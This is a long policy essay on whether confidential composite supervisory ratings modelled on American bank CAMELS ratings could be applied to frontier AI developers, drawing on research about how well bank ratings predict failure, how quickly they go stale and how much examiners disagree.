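# Could confidential composite supervisory ratings work for frontier AI developers?

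## What a supervisory rating is, and the question for AI developers

A supervisory rating is a grade that a public authority gives a firm after examining it from the inside. The best-known case is American banking, where examiners give every bank an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) under a system commonly called CAMELS. They first grade six aspects of the bank, whose initials give the system its name: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The bank's directors and senior managers learn the result, but the bank may not share it with depositors, shareholders or rival banks without its regulator's permission.

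Governments are working out how to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models, and several of the designs under discussion come from finance. They could also borrow from bank supervision by giving each company a confidential grade for its safety practices. Whether they should depends a good deal on what such grades do for bank regulators.

### From examination to grade

Four federal agencies assign the ratings: the Federal Reserve, the National Credit Union Administration, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and, for national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The ratings cover more than 8,500 institutions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). State banking departments use the same scale. The rating system's shared text comes from the Federal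 Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), an interagency body that Congress set up in 1978 after a run of bank failures in which regulators had disagreed about which banks needed watching.

In an examination, usually held every twelve or eighteen months, examiners inspect a bank's records, systems and staff. At a large bank, they can read loan files, check the models the bank uses to simulate a loss of funding, test the filters meant to catch money laundering, and assess the people in charge. They then grade the six components. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses, and asset quality depends mostly on whether borrowers will repay. The management grade covers how well directors and executives find and control the bank's risks. Earnings are the bank's profit, and liquidity is its ability to pay out cash on demand. Sensitivity to market risk, added in 1996, is how much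 a change in interest rates, exchange rates or prices would harm the bank.

Last comes the composite rating, the single grade for the whole bank. The definitions below condense the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996).

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Supervisor's response | Prospect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect; minor weaknesses | Routine | Resistant to outside shocks |
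| 2 | Fundamentally sound; moderate weaknesses that the board can and will correct | Informal and limited | Stable |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses; management may be unable or unwilling to fix them in time | More than normal supervision, possibly enforcement | Unlikely |
| 4 | Unsafe practices or conditions; serious problems that the board is not resolving | Close attention and, in most cases, formal enforcement | A distinct possibility |
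| 5 | Extremely unsafe; problems beyond management's control | Constant attention; the bank needs outside help at once | Highly probable |

On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) issued a revision that keeps this basic structure and recommended that the agencies adopt it. OCC examiners will keep applying the older text until the OCC adopts the revision through its own process, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

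The composite rating is not an average of the component ratings. A bank with a 4 for management and a 2 for each of the other five components averages about 2.3, which rounds to 2. But under the 1996 definitions, a bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than 3, so this bank would normally get a 3 at best. Examiners also weight the components differently for each bank. Market risk, for example, counts for more at a bank that trades heavily than at a small-town lender. Management gets "special consideration" at every bank, on the grounds that a bank's ability to cope with change depends on it, though the FFIEC (2026) proposed in May to drop that phrase. The FFIEC conceded in 1996 that nobody could remove subjectivity from the rating process. It also kept comparisons with peer banks out of the definitions, so that examiners would not rely on statistics to justify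 a rating.

Bank regulators do not always want a composite rating. When the Federal Reserve proposed a separate rating system for the largest bank holding companies, it planned to rate capital, liquidity and governance without combining them into an overall rating, as the consultancy FedFin noted at the time. That precedent complicates the case for giving AI developers a single grade, because they resemble the largest banks in size and complexity far more than they resemble community lenders.

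### What a grade sets in motion

Supervision tightens when a bank's rating falls from 2 to 3. Under Federal Reserve rules, a state-chartered member bank with up to $3 billion in assets is examined every eighteen months if it is rated 1 or 2, and every twelve months otherwise. Banks with worse ratings can also expect targeted examinations in between, and they pay more for deposit insurance because the rating is part of the premium formula.

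Limits on expansion probably hurt more. A bank needs a 2 or better on both the composite and the management component to count as "well managed". The law firm Debevoise explains in *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) that the bank's parent company needs that status to use its full powers to enter financial businesses and buy financial firms. Since 2014 the Federal Reserve has warned that a bank rated 3 will get approval for a takeover only in very limited circumstances. If a bank is rated 4 or 5, the law restricts large payouts to departing executives, and regulators can veto new executives at a bank in troubled condition.

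A poor grade weighs heavily in a regulator's decision whether to issue an enforcement order, a formal and legally binding instruction to correct a fault, but it does not automatically lead to one. By statute, regulators may treat an uncorrected poor grade for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity as an unsafe practice in itself, which is legal grounds for an order.

### Why supervisors bother with a grade

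Examiners could do most of this without reducing their findings to a number. To explain why they use ratings anyway, James Bergin and Kevin Stiroh (2021), in *Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?*, reviewed the reasons regulators gave each time they adopted or changed a rating system. They found that the stated purpose had shifted. John Heimann, who chaired the FFIEC when it developed the original scale, said its primary purpose was to identify the banks that needed special attention, so that regulators could send their scarce examiners there. Using ratings to communicate with the banks came later. Boards did not routinely see the component grades until about the start of 1997, and Bergin and Stiroh found no official release before 2004 that named communication with management as a purpose.

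Their own answer is discipline and communication. A supervisor has wide power over private firms, and having to grade them all on one scale makes it use that power with some rigour and consistency. The grade also sums up a long examination in a form that a board cannot easily misread.

Bergin and Stiroh then distinguish three ways a rating can change what a bank does. It can inform the people in charge. It can restrict the activity that caused the concern, as when a bank with poor consumer compliance may not open new branches. Or it can impose a penalty unrelated to the fault, such as barring acquisitions by a bank with weak money-laundering controls, so that the whole firm wants a better grade. Such broad penalties are powerful, but Bergin and Stiroh warn that they become harder to defend when the information behind a rating goes stale quickly and the rating is slow to change. In AI, a new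 model can change a developer's risks within weeks of an examination.

Bergin and Stiroh both worked for the Federal Reserve System when they wrote the article, which describes the purposes of ratings but does not test whether ratings achieve them. They note that Congress and the agencies have attached more and more consequences to the grade since the 1970s, perhaps too many. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and ask whether banks might learn to improve their ratings without becoming any safer. They expect the judgement of trained examiners, the breadth of the examination and confidentiality to limit this, but leave the question of how well these defences work to further research.

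### Supervising AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition and usually base it on computing power. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) would include any organisation with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though he acknowledges that this measures the scale of training, not capability. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported it, sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations but also requires more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

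Most AI law so far consists of fixed duties. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS found four that recur in American and foreign legislation. One is the duty to maintain a safety framework, a developer's account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Three states had enacted statutes built around such frameworks by August 2026, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes a looser arrangement, in which the law sets a broad principle, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and regulators closely watch how each company meets it.

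A supervisor has continuing access to a firm's private information and discretion over how to act on it. The argument for supervising banks is that a bank can obey every written rule and still be run dangerously. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills applies this argument to AI. Nobody yet knows which rules would make frontier AI safe, and rigid rules written now would soon be out of date. Wills therefore proposes that the legislature forbid training above a set amount of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on safety measures and test results, ask for more where something looked wrong, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good practice from one company to another. If they found serious danger, they could delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence. They would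 also learn about unannounced models that a company uses internally.

Wills identifies several risks. Supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that can pay them far more than the state does, a mild form of what economists call regulatory capture. They may use their discretion arbitrarily. The secrets they collect make them a target for hackers, and their remit may grow until it distracts them from the gravest risks. Wills judges that none of this defeats the proposal, but this judgement is based on analogies with banking, aviation and nuclear power, since no government has yet supervised AI developers this way for long enough to test it. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should supervise only where no other kind of regulation would work and where the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion.

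Later advocates of the idea want supervision to be continuous and dedicated. Continuous supervision involves a steady flow of data and meetings, plus unscheduled inquiries and occasional deep investigations. Dedicated supervision means a team follows one company and knows it well; in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Advocates argue that some of the worst AI risks may arise inside the company between releases, when an inspection tied to a product launch would miss them. Such teams are expensive, but only a handful of American companies work at the frontier. Working closely with one company makes capture more likely, which bank supervisors try to counter by rotating staff and by examining one issue across several firms at once. A harder problem is that AI has no agreed measure of danger comparable to those examiners use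 in finance and nuclear power.

### Proposals that come close to a rating

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for a government supervisor to give AI developers a confidential composite rating. The closest is probably *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which sorts frameworks into six tiers of quality and suggests, as one option, that outside auditors do the grading with access to confidential information and key staff. But it grades a company's framework rather than the whole company, and the auditor need not be a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies, from C+ for Anthropic down to F, but publishes the results.

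Pranav Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from bank capital rules instead. Mehta scores each model that a developer uses internally on three separate metrics, and worse scores bring tighter controls, such as network isolation or slower deployment. One metric multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both scored from 0 to 1, to estimate how much damage the model could do if it were misaligned. Another counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, weighted by their independence and access. For a fully independent tester, 100 hours count as 20 if the tester can only send the model queries, and as 100 if the tester has access to its internals. Mehta calls these access weights placeholders. The damage formula also needs someone to check its results, because a very capable model in a sealed environment has a reach near zero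 and would score as almost harmless. Mehta adds a minimum value for reach to prevent this.

The most prominent plan in Washington would copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas's version relies mainly on examinations and includes no rating. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that it was still unclear what kind of assessments the administration's version would involve.

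### Two questions

There is no working example to inspect, so the idea has to be judged on two questions. The experience of banks and other industries is relevant to both.

A composite rating contains no facts that examiners haven't already gathered. It still helps a regulator sort 8,500 institutions, because no one can keep thousands of banks in mind. A supervisor with a team at each of half a dozen AI developers doesn't need to sort them, so Heimann's original reason for ratings mostly doesn't apply. But examiners who had to settle on a number would still have to decide whether good security makes up for thin testing, and they would leave a record that others could later compare with what happened. Bank ratings can be checked this way because the scale describes how close a bank is to failing, and enough banks have failed to test it. Ratings of AI developers would be harder to check, because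 a developer can be financially healthy and still dangerous, and it may run large risks for years before anything happens.

A rating could change developers' conduct for the worse. Ratings do affect what banks do. The FFIEC cites research in which banks lent substantially less after a downgrade, even when the researchers tried to account for other causes. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the grade rewards. Bergin and Stiroh imagine a bank that would have its dividends halted for poor capital planning but would only be fined for poor money-laundering controls, so it puts its effort into capital planning. If a grade decided when an AI company could release its next model, the company would have a strong incentive to produce whatever examiners count, and some incentive not to write down an unfavorable finding.

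Secrecy affects both answers. A developer will probably share more with a supervisor who keeps the information confidential, and some of that information should stay secret anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, points out that no FINRA examination has ever yielded information that was itself a national security asset, and an examination of a frontier model might. A developer also can't advertise a secret grade, which removes one motive to game it. But outsiders can't check a grade they never see, so secrecy can hide a supervisor's leniency toward a company. The secrecy is never complete, either. Bergin and Stiroh mention banks that seem to choose not to expand although no public restriction prevents it, and an observer can guess that a poor rating is the reason. There are only a few frontier developers, and the industry watches their every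 launch, so an unexplained delay would invite the same guess.

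## Did CAMELS ratings predict bank failures?

Around 550 American banks failed between 2000 and 2023. CAMELS ratings are secret, but Federal Reserve economists can study them. In the fullest recent study, *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), Correia and Luck of the Federal Reserve and Verner of MIT matched the records of more than 200,000 examinations with the quarterly accounts of about 10,000 banks. They counted a bank as failed if it closed and the authorities either liquidated it or sold some or all of its deposit business to another bank.

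CAMELS ratings were very good at identifying banks that would fail within a year, but much less useful for identifying those that would fail several years later.

### The last year before failure

The table gives the share of composite ratings at each grade, counted quarter by quarter.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that survived | 33% | 57% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Failing banks, last five years | 6% | 46% | 12% | 13% | 24% |
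| Failing banks, last year | 1% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 70% |

In their last year, 70% of failing banks were rated 5, and only 7% were rated 1 or 2. Silicon Valley Bank, which had a composite rating of 2 before it collapsed in 2023, was a rare exception. Failing banks' ratings worsened by about 2.5 points on average over their last five years, and by similar amounts at small and large banks. But Correia and colleagues caution that their findings are largely about smaller, state-chartered community banks.

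In the same data, almost no banks rated 1 or 2 failed within three years, compared with about 6% of banks rated 4 and about 30% of banks rated 5. The jump between 4 and 5 fits an older result from Wheelock and Wilson's *The contribution of on-site examination ratings* (1999). Wheelock and Wilson used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a bank that has survived so far will fail next. They found that ratings helped to explain this chance, and that a downgrade raised it more when the bank's rating was already weak.

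The usual summary of a test like this is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In the table, treating only a 5 as a warning flags 70% of the banks about to fail and about 1% of the survivors. Including 4s raises those shares to 87% and 3%, and including 3s as well raises them to 93% and 10%. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of survivors wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing bank has a worse rating than a randomly chosen survivor, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect test 100%.

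Correia and colleagues report an AUC of 96% for failure within a year, and the rounded figures in the table are enough to reproduce it. That is unusually high, since models that predict national financial crises from credit and asset prices typically score 65% to 75%. The bank model also included each bank's age, which let it rank banks that share a grade. It could identify about 75% of failures while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of survivors, or close to 90% of failures while wrongly flagging about 5% of survivors.

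### How many alarms are false

A false alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of surviving banks are flagged. The share of flags that turn out to be wrong is far higher, because so few banks fail.

In an illustrative banking system of 7,000 banks, 23 fail each year, which is roughly the real yearly average for 2000–2023. A rating that catches 75% of failures would flag 17 of the 23. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 6,977 banks, that adds 70 false alarms, so four out of five of the 87 flagged banks would survive the year. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of failures, with a 5% false alarm rate, would flag four more failing banks and add about 280 more false alarms.

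Bank failures also come in clusters. In a year with only three failures, the same rule would flag about two of them and still flag 70 banks that survived.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged banks. If the supervisor only sends examiners back sooner, then 70 unnecessary visits are a modest burden for finding 17 failing banks. Heimann intended the original scale for this use. If the flag also blocks takeovers and raises insurance premiums, 70 banks a year face those penalties without going on to fail. The case for attaching automatic penalties to a rating is therefore weaker than it appears from an AUC of 96%.

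A supervisor of AI developers would struggle to measure the error rate of its ratings. If it rated six developers once a year with a 1% false alarm rate, it would see one false alarm about every seventeen years. Until then, it could not tell whether the true rate was 1% or 10%. Cole and Gunther (1995) note in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* that a statistical model of bank failure typically needs data on 50 to 100 failures, and waiting for that many AI catastrophes would be unacceptable.

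### Several years ahead

In an appendix, Correia and colleagues compare ratings with three simple measures that anyone can compute from a bank's published accounts: net income relative to assets, reliance on time deposits (a relatively expensive kind of funding) and loan growth over the previous three years. Every model also includes the bank's age. To avoid overstating the models' accuracy, they fitted each one on data up to a given year and then used it to predict later failures. The table shows the resulting AUCs.

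| Failure occurs | Ratings | Income and funding | Loan growth | All three account measures | Accounts and ratings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 96% | 93% | 72% | 94% | 96% |
| In two to three years | 76% | 81% | 67% | 83% | 86% |
| In four to five years | 66% | 72% | 74% | 78% | 79% |

CAMELS ratings predicted bank failures slightly better than measures from banks' accounts (income, funding and loan growth) one year ahead. Income and funding were better predictors than the ratings two to three years ahead. At four to five years, even loan growth alone was a better predictor, and the three account measures together outperformed the ratings by twelve points.

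Loan growth explains much of the gap. A bank can grow quickly by lending to riskier borrowers, and its accounts look excellent at first because new loans take time to go bad. The banks whose lending grew fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, yet examiners rated them only slightly worse than slow-growing banks. Between 2000 and 2007, American credit grew historically fast, while the share of banks rated 3, 4 or 5 stayed historically low. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive" in conference slides also titled *Supervising Failing Banks*.

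The study suggests two possible reasons, though it can't distinguish between them. Examiners may underestimate risk in good times, as bank investors do. Or they may see the risk but hesitate, because holding back a bank that later turns out to be sound does economic and political harm. The second reason would apply at least as strongly to AI, where a supervisor might have to mark down a fast-growing company that had never had a serious accident. Early warning also matters more in AI. A warning a year before a bank fails still leaves time to find a buyer and protect depositors. For an AI developer, the useful warning would come before a dangerous model existed, and the bank ratings were worst at giving early warnings.

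### How fast a rating goes stale

A rating describes a bank on the date of its last examination. In the late 1980s, many American banks went several years between examinations, which allowed Cole and Gunther to measure how quickly the information in a rating loses its value. (The system was then called CAMEL, without the S.)

The researchers first built a statistical model to compare with the ratings. It used seven figures from banks' published accounts, including equity, overdue loans, net income and large certificates of deposit, which depositors can withdraw quickly. They fitted it to accounts from the end of 1985 and to the failures that followed. They then used it with accounts from the end of 1987 to rank 9,880 banks by their risk of failing between April 1988 and March 1990, a period in which 244 of them failed. They also ranked the banks by composite rating, breaking ties with the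 average of the component ratings, a method they admit is somewhat ad hoc. For each ranking, they counted how many of the failed banks were in the worst-ranked tenth.

| Banks included | Number of banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated on data from the last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Rated on data from the last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
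| Rated on data from the last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Rated on data from any time in 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All banks, however old the rating | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Fresh ratings predicted bank failures slightly better than the model did, but ratings more than two quarters old did clearly worse. Among the 2,008 banks whose ratings were based on data from 1986 or earlier, the ratings identified 59% of failures, compared with 95% for the model.

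Cole and Gunther caution that supervisors designed the ratings to summarise a bank's condition, not to measure its probability of failure, and that supervisors hope to rescue some of the banks they rate 5. That is a fair defence of the distinction between a 1 and a 2, but it is weaker at the bottom of the scale, where a 5 was then defined to mean that near-term failure was extremely likely.

They also caution that part of the model's success is due to examiners, who make banks admit to bad loans and so correct the accounts that the model uses. Correia and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison, noting that with less supervision the accounts might deteriorate and predict failure less well. AI developers don't file quarterly safety accounts in a standard form, so a supervisor would have to create the equivalent before it could run any such model.

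In *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, Hirtle and Lopez (1999) used about 49,000 full examinations from 1989 to 1995 to test whether a bank's previous rating helped predict its next one, beyond what its current financial accounts showed. If it did, the earlier examination had produced private information that was still useful. They fitted one model with the previous rating and one without it, used each to forecast the following year's ratings, and scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the rating that examiners actually assigned.

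A bank's old rating helped forecast its new one for six to twelve quarters (one and a half to three years). In the 1990 data, for banks examined within the previous six quarters, the model that included the old rating correctly forecast about 75% of new ratings, against 67% for the model without it. For banks with older ratings, both models were right only about 40% of the time. Once a rating was more than three years old, using it usually made the forecast worse. Ratings became outdated faster in the early years of the sample, when the banking industry was in trouble. For banks rated 3, 4 or 5, the old rating helped for only three to six quarters.

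These results look more favorable to examiners than Cole and Gunther's two quarters, but they don't conflict, because an old rating can be a worse predictor than this quarter's accounts and still add information to them. Hirtle and Lopez treat their range as an upper limit because the old information is worthless by that point. They conclude that the annual examinations Congress required from 1991 are reasonable.

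Outdated ratings probably don't explain the poor long-range forecasts of recent decades. When Correia and colleagues restricted their sample to examination dates, so that every rating was new, the gaps between ratings and accounts stayed about the same, and examiners still missed the failures that were four or five years away.

AI developers' risks can change within weeks. This makes them more like the troubled banks, whose ratings could be out of date in nine months, so an annual rating would probably be too infrequent for AI developers.

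### What examiners know that outsiders don't

If a CAMELS rating contained only information from a bank's published accounts, supervisors would not need to examine the bank to produce it. Several studies have tried to measure how much information examiners add.

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) examined the Federal Reserve's ratings of bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. These ratings are separate from CAMELS but also run from 1 to 5. Six financial ratios explained 68% of the variation in them, and a model with 29 accounting variables explained 70%. Market data added about one percentage point for companies with traded shares. The remaining 30% or so is a mixture of private information and the examiner's judgement.

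Ratings differed more from the model's predictions when examiners worked on site and when the company was within fifty miles of the local Federal Reserve office, which suggests that some of the difference came from information the accounts left out. But some examiners were consistently tougher than others, and ratings as a whole were lenient before crises and strict after them. Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that banks rated more leniently than their accounts predicted went on to have more bad loans. In those cases, the examiner's judgement may have made the rating less accurate than a formula.

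How accurately outsiders can predict CAMELS ratings changes over time. In *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings* (2019), Gaul, Jones and Uysal used eight accounting variables to forecast which of about 6,000 national banks would be rated 3, 4 or 5 within the next year. A standard logit model, long familiar to bank regulators, did about as well as the other statistical-learning methods they tried. The accuracy of all the methods declined from the 1980s until the 2008 crisis, dropped sharply just after it, and then began to recover.

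Market prices are another possible alternative to supervisory ratings. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) compared how well supervisors and investors judged large bank holding companies, using data that the catalogue record dates to 1989–1992. Supervisors were generally worse than both the stock and bond markets at predicting changes in a company's performance, except just after an on-site inspection. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other. Supervisors and shareholders had much less in common, perhaps because shareholders gain when a risky bet pays off and supervisors don't. The study tested predictions of future performance, not failure, so it doesn't contradict the strong one-year results. But it covers the largest bank companies, which are the ones AI developers most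 resemble.

Share prices are unlikely to measure AI safety as well as they measure bank risk, because they reflect losses to shareholders, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. Without good accounts or share prices to compare them with, an AI supervisor's ratings would be harder to check than bank ratings, but they might also add more information.

The best sign that examiners know something beyond a bank's accounts is that ratings and accounts together predict failure better than either alone. Correia and colleagues set a threshold strict enough to catch only a tenth of the coming failures, then measured what share of the flagged banks failed within a year. The share was 28% using ratings, 30% using accounts, and 50% using both. Combining them greatly reduced false alarms, although it barely changed the AUC. The examiners' extra knowledge may have been about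 the bank itself or about what their own agency was about to do.

### Supervisors close the banks they rate

The one-year record is harder to interpret because supervisors can close banks, so the agency that assigns a bank a 5 often has a say in whether it fails.

Correia and colleagues use the day of the week on which banks failed to show how often closure is the supervisor's choice. Of 557 commercial bank failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day for closing banks. Between 1865 and 1935, before and just after federal deposit insurance began, failures were spread almost evenly over the working week because owners or panicking depositors usually decided when a bank closed.

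Examiners also influence the figures that justify a closure. A bank's legal status depends on its equity, or capital. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards, compared with 3% for survivors. A failing bank's equity typically fell by about 9 percentage points of assets over five years, about 4 of them through revisions to accounts it had already filed. In a later version of the paper, Correia and colleagues describe closures as decisions based on hard information about equity, but add that supervision partly produces this information. An examination can therefore lead to a poor rating, a write-down and a closure within a few months. During the 2008 crisis, banks that happened to get stricter examiners were more likely to fail than similar banks with more lenient ones.

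So was the 96% just supervisors predicting themselves? Several facts suggest that it mostly was not.

The failed banks really were in bad shape. The FDIC lost an average of 23 cents for every dollar of a failed bank's assets, which would be hard to explain if supervisors had been closing healthy banks. The banks' accounts also predicted failure nearly as well without the ratings. Their one-year AUC fell only from 93.3% to 92.9% when the figures were used as first filed, without later revisions. Failures were also predictable before supervisors took control of closures. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) found that simple accounting measures predicted failures from 1863 to 2024, with an AUC of about 86% for the period before deposit insurance.

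Supervisors probably had less control over the timing of the 28 failures that didn't happen on a Friday. Those banks had an average rating of 4.4 beforehand, compared with 4.9 for the Friday closures. Examiners had noticed the trouble in most of the non-Friday cases too, though they were a little less sure of it. But 28 banks are too few to conclude much from that difference.

It seems that examiners could recognise a failing bank, and that their control over closures made the ratings look somewhat more precise than they were, especially about timing. Nobody has worked out how much of the 96% is due to that control.

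### Failures that never happened

Early intervention biases the record in the opposite direction. If examiners rate a bank 5 and save it by forcing it to raise money, the rating will look like a false alarm in the data. Correia and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their results. About 70% of banks rated 5 did not fail within three years, even though a 5 officially means that failure is highly probable. Some of those ratings were presumably too harsh, and others were correct warnings that somebody acted on.

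*Troubled Banks* (Oshinsky and Olin, 2005), which also appeared in the FDIC Banking Review, models four possible outcomes for a problem bank. It can fail, recover, merge with another bank, or remain a problem. Still, banks rarely failed without warning. *What Matters in Survival Banking* (2008), a PCBB newsletter for bankers, reports on an FDIC review of 1,996 banks rated 4 or 5 at some time between 1990 and 2002. In that review, 96% of the banks that failed had first appeared on the problem-bank list.

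Mergers are particularly hard to classify. The FDIC encourages troubled banks to look for a merger partner, and a failing bank that finds one in time does not count as a failure. *Why Do Some Troubled Banks Fail Instead of Merge?* compares more than 4,000 merged banks with 466 failed ones from 2001 to 2019. Among banks with similar early signs of failure, those that merged had controlled their costs and risks better, which made them attractive to buyers. Their managers deserve some of the credit, so not every surviving bank rated 5 is a success for supervision.

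To separate rescues from false alarms, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same bank if the supervisor had left it alone. They can partly estimate this in banking, because there are thousands of banks to compare and, when one closes, the sale of its assets shows how far they fell short of its debts. If an AI supervisor gave a developer a 5 and stopped it from releasing a model, no similar event would show whether the rating was right. The developer could say that the model had been safe all along, and the supervisor could say that it had prevented a disaster.

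## The same bank rated by federal and state examiners

Many state-chartered American banks have two supervisors, a state banking department and a federal agency, which take turns examining them. This makes it possible to compare how different supervisors rate the same bank, though not at the same point in its history. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC if it hasn't. A 1994 law encouraged alternating examinations to spare banks two a year, and the agencies now follow a fixed schedule.

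The schedule determines which agency examines a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition. Over many rotations, both agencies should therefore see the same banks in the same condition on average. If one agency consistently gives worse ratings, the difference comes from the examiners, not the banks.

### How much tougher federal examiners are

Federal examiners downgrade banks almost twice as often as state examiners do, according to *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014). In the raw counts for 1996 to 2010, published in an earlier draft (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), federal agencies made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the downgrades that included ratings of 3 or worse, where the serious penalties begin. State examiners partly reversed this by making 55% of the upgrades.

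On average, a bank's rating got 0.07 points worse at a federal examination and 0.05 points better at the state examination that followed. Since ratings move in whole grades, 0.07 points means that about one bank in fourteen dropped a grade, net of those that rose. The gap appeared in all six components and was widest for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. The gap may understate the real difference, because banks seem to have put their books in better order before federal examinations.

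The researchers found two main reasons for the states' leniency. State examiners cared more about the local economy and went easiest on banks where unemployment was high. State departments also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the "revolving door" theory, in which examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them.

The evidence leans towards the federal examiners being right, though the gap in ratings alone doesn't show this. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay the government money they took in the 2008 crisis. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the rotation, because it compares states that also differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether the two agencies might be usefully dividing the work, with one doing a quick check and the other a thorough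 one. They thought this unlikely, because the states were undoing federal downgrades and were most lenient in hard times, when thorough examinations matter most.

### How much depends on the individual examiner

Examiners also differ from their own colleagues. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) followed 2,272 lead examiners through 13,020 examinations between 1998 and early 2020. They predicted each bank's rating from its accounts, its state and the date, then measured whether each examiner was habitually harsher or more lenient than predicted. The standard deviation of these differences between examiners was 0.135 points, after correcting for measurement error. The average gap between federal and state examiners in the same data was about half that, and examiners varied as much within each group as they did overall.

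Agarwal and colleagues describe the variation due to examiners as one-quarter as large as the total variation in ratings. They are comparing standard deviations, which are 0.135 points for examiners, 0.48 for the same bank over time, and 0.66 across all examinations. A share of variation usually means a share of variance, which is the square of these ratios. By that measure, examiners' habits account for about 8% of the variation in a bank's rating over time and about 4% of the variation across all ratings.

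Those shares are small, but they matter a lot to a bank on the border between two grades. In the researchers' simulations, a bank that deserved a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse because of who examined it, and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1. By comparison, only 6.7% of banks rated 2 moved to a 3 at their next examination for any reason. A change of examiner may therefore explain many of the downgrades that block a takeover or raise an insurance premium better than any change in the bank does.

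*Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of the study, traces the disagreement to three causes. Examiners apply judgement even to fairly objective matters such as capital. They give management, the most subjective component, nearly half the total weight. They also weight the components differently, so two examiners who agree on all six ratings can still give different composites.

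Examiners' judgement is still useful, because the part of a rating that the accounts couldn't explain helped predict which banks' loans would soon go bad. But in *Noisy Experts?*, the examiners whose ratings differed most from the predicted ones were no better than their colleagues at forecasting trouble. A composite recalculated with fixed weights, including 29% for management, predicted loan problems in the next quarter slightly better than the actual composite did, but was worse at predicting the bank's next rating. The paper concludes that supervisors should moderately limit examiners' discretion rather than abolish it.

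### Strict supervision in the 2008 crisis

Researchers can't measure how strictness affects a bank just by comparing banks that had federal examinations with banks that didn't, because federal agencies take over examinations when a bank gets into trouble. They lead about 87% of examinations in a failing bank's last year, compared with 60% across all banks. The comparison would make federal examiners appear to have caused the trouble that brought them in.

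Correia and colleagues avoided this problem by using the examination schedule. They took banks whose last four examinations before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 had alternated between state and federal agencies. A bank whose most recent examination was led by the state was due for a federal one early in the crisis, and vice versa. Before the crisis the two groups had similar ratings, size, profits, funding and capital, so which agency was due to examine a bank next was close to random.

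The toss had lasting effects because examiners were overstretched. They concentrated on banks already marked as troubled, so a harsh first examination led to more scrutiny later. The two groups' ratings did not converge until 2014.

The table shows the estimated effect of having at least one federal examination in the eighteen months after Lehman's collapse. Most outcomes run to the end of 2013.

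| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 3 or worse | +9.5 percentage points | 21% |
| Public enforcement action | +5.7 points | 18% |
| Failure | +3.2 points | 3.4% |
| Total dividends, relative to pre-crisis assets | −1.4 points | 11% |
| Loan growth | −5.8 points | 14% |
| Days from Lehman's collapse to closure (failed banks) | −432 | 962 |
| FDIC's loss, relative to assets (failed banks) | −9.2 points | 22% |

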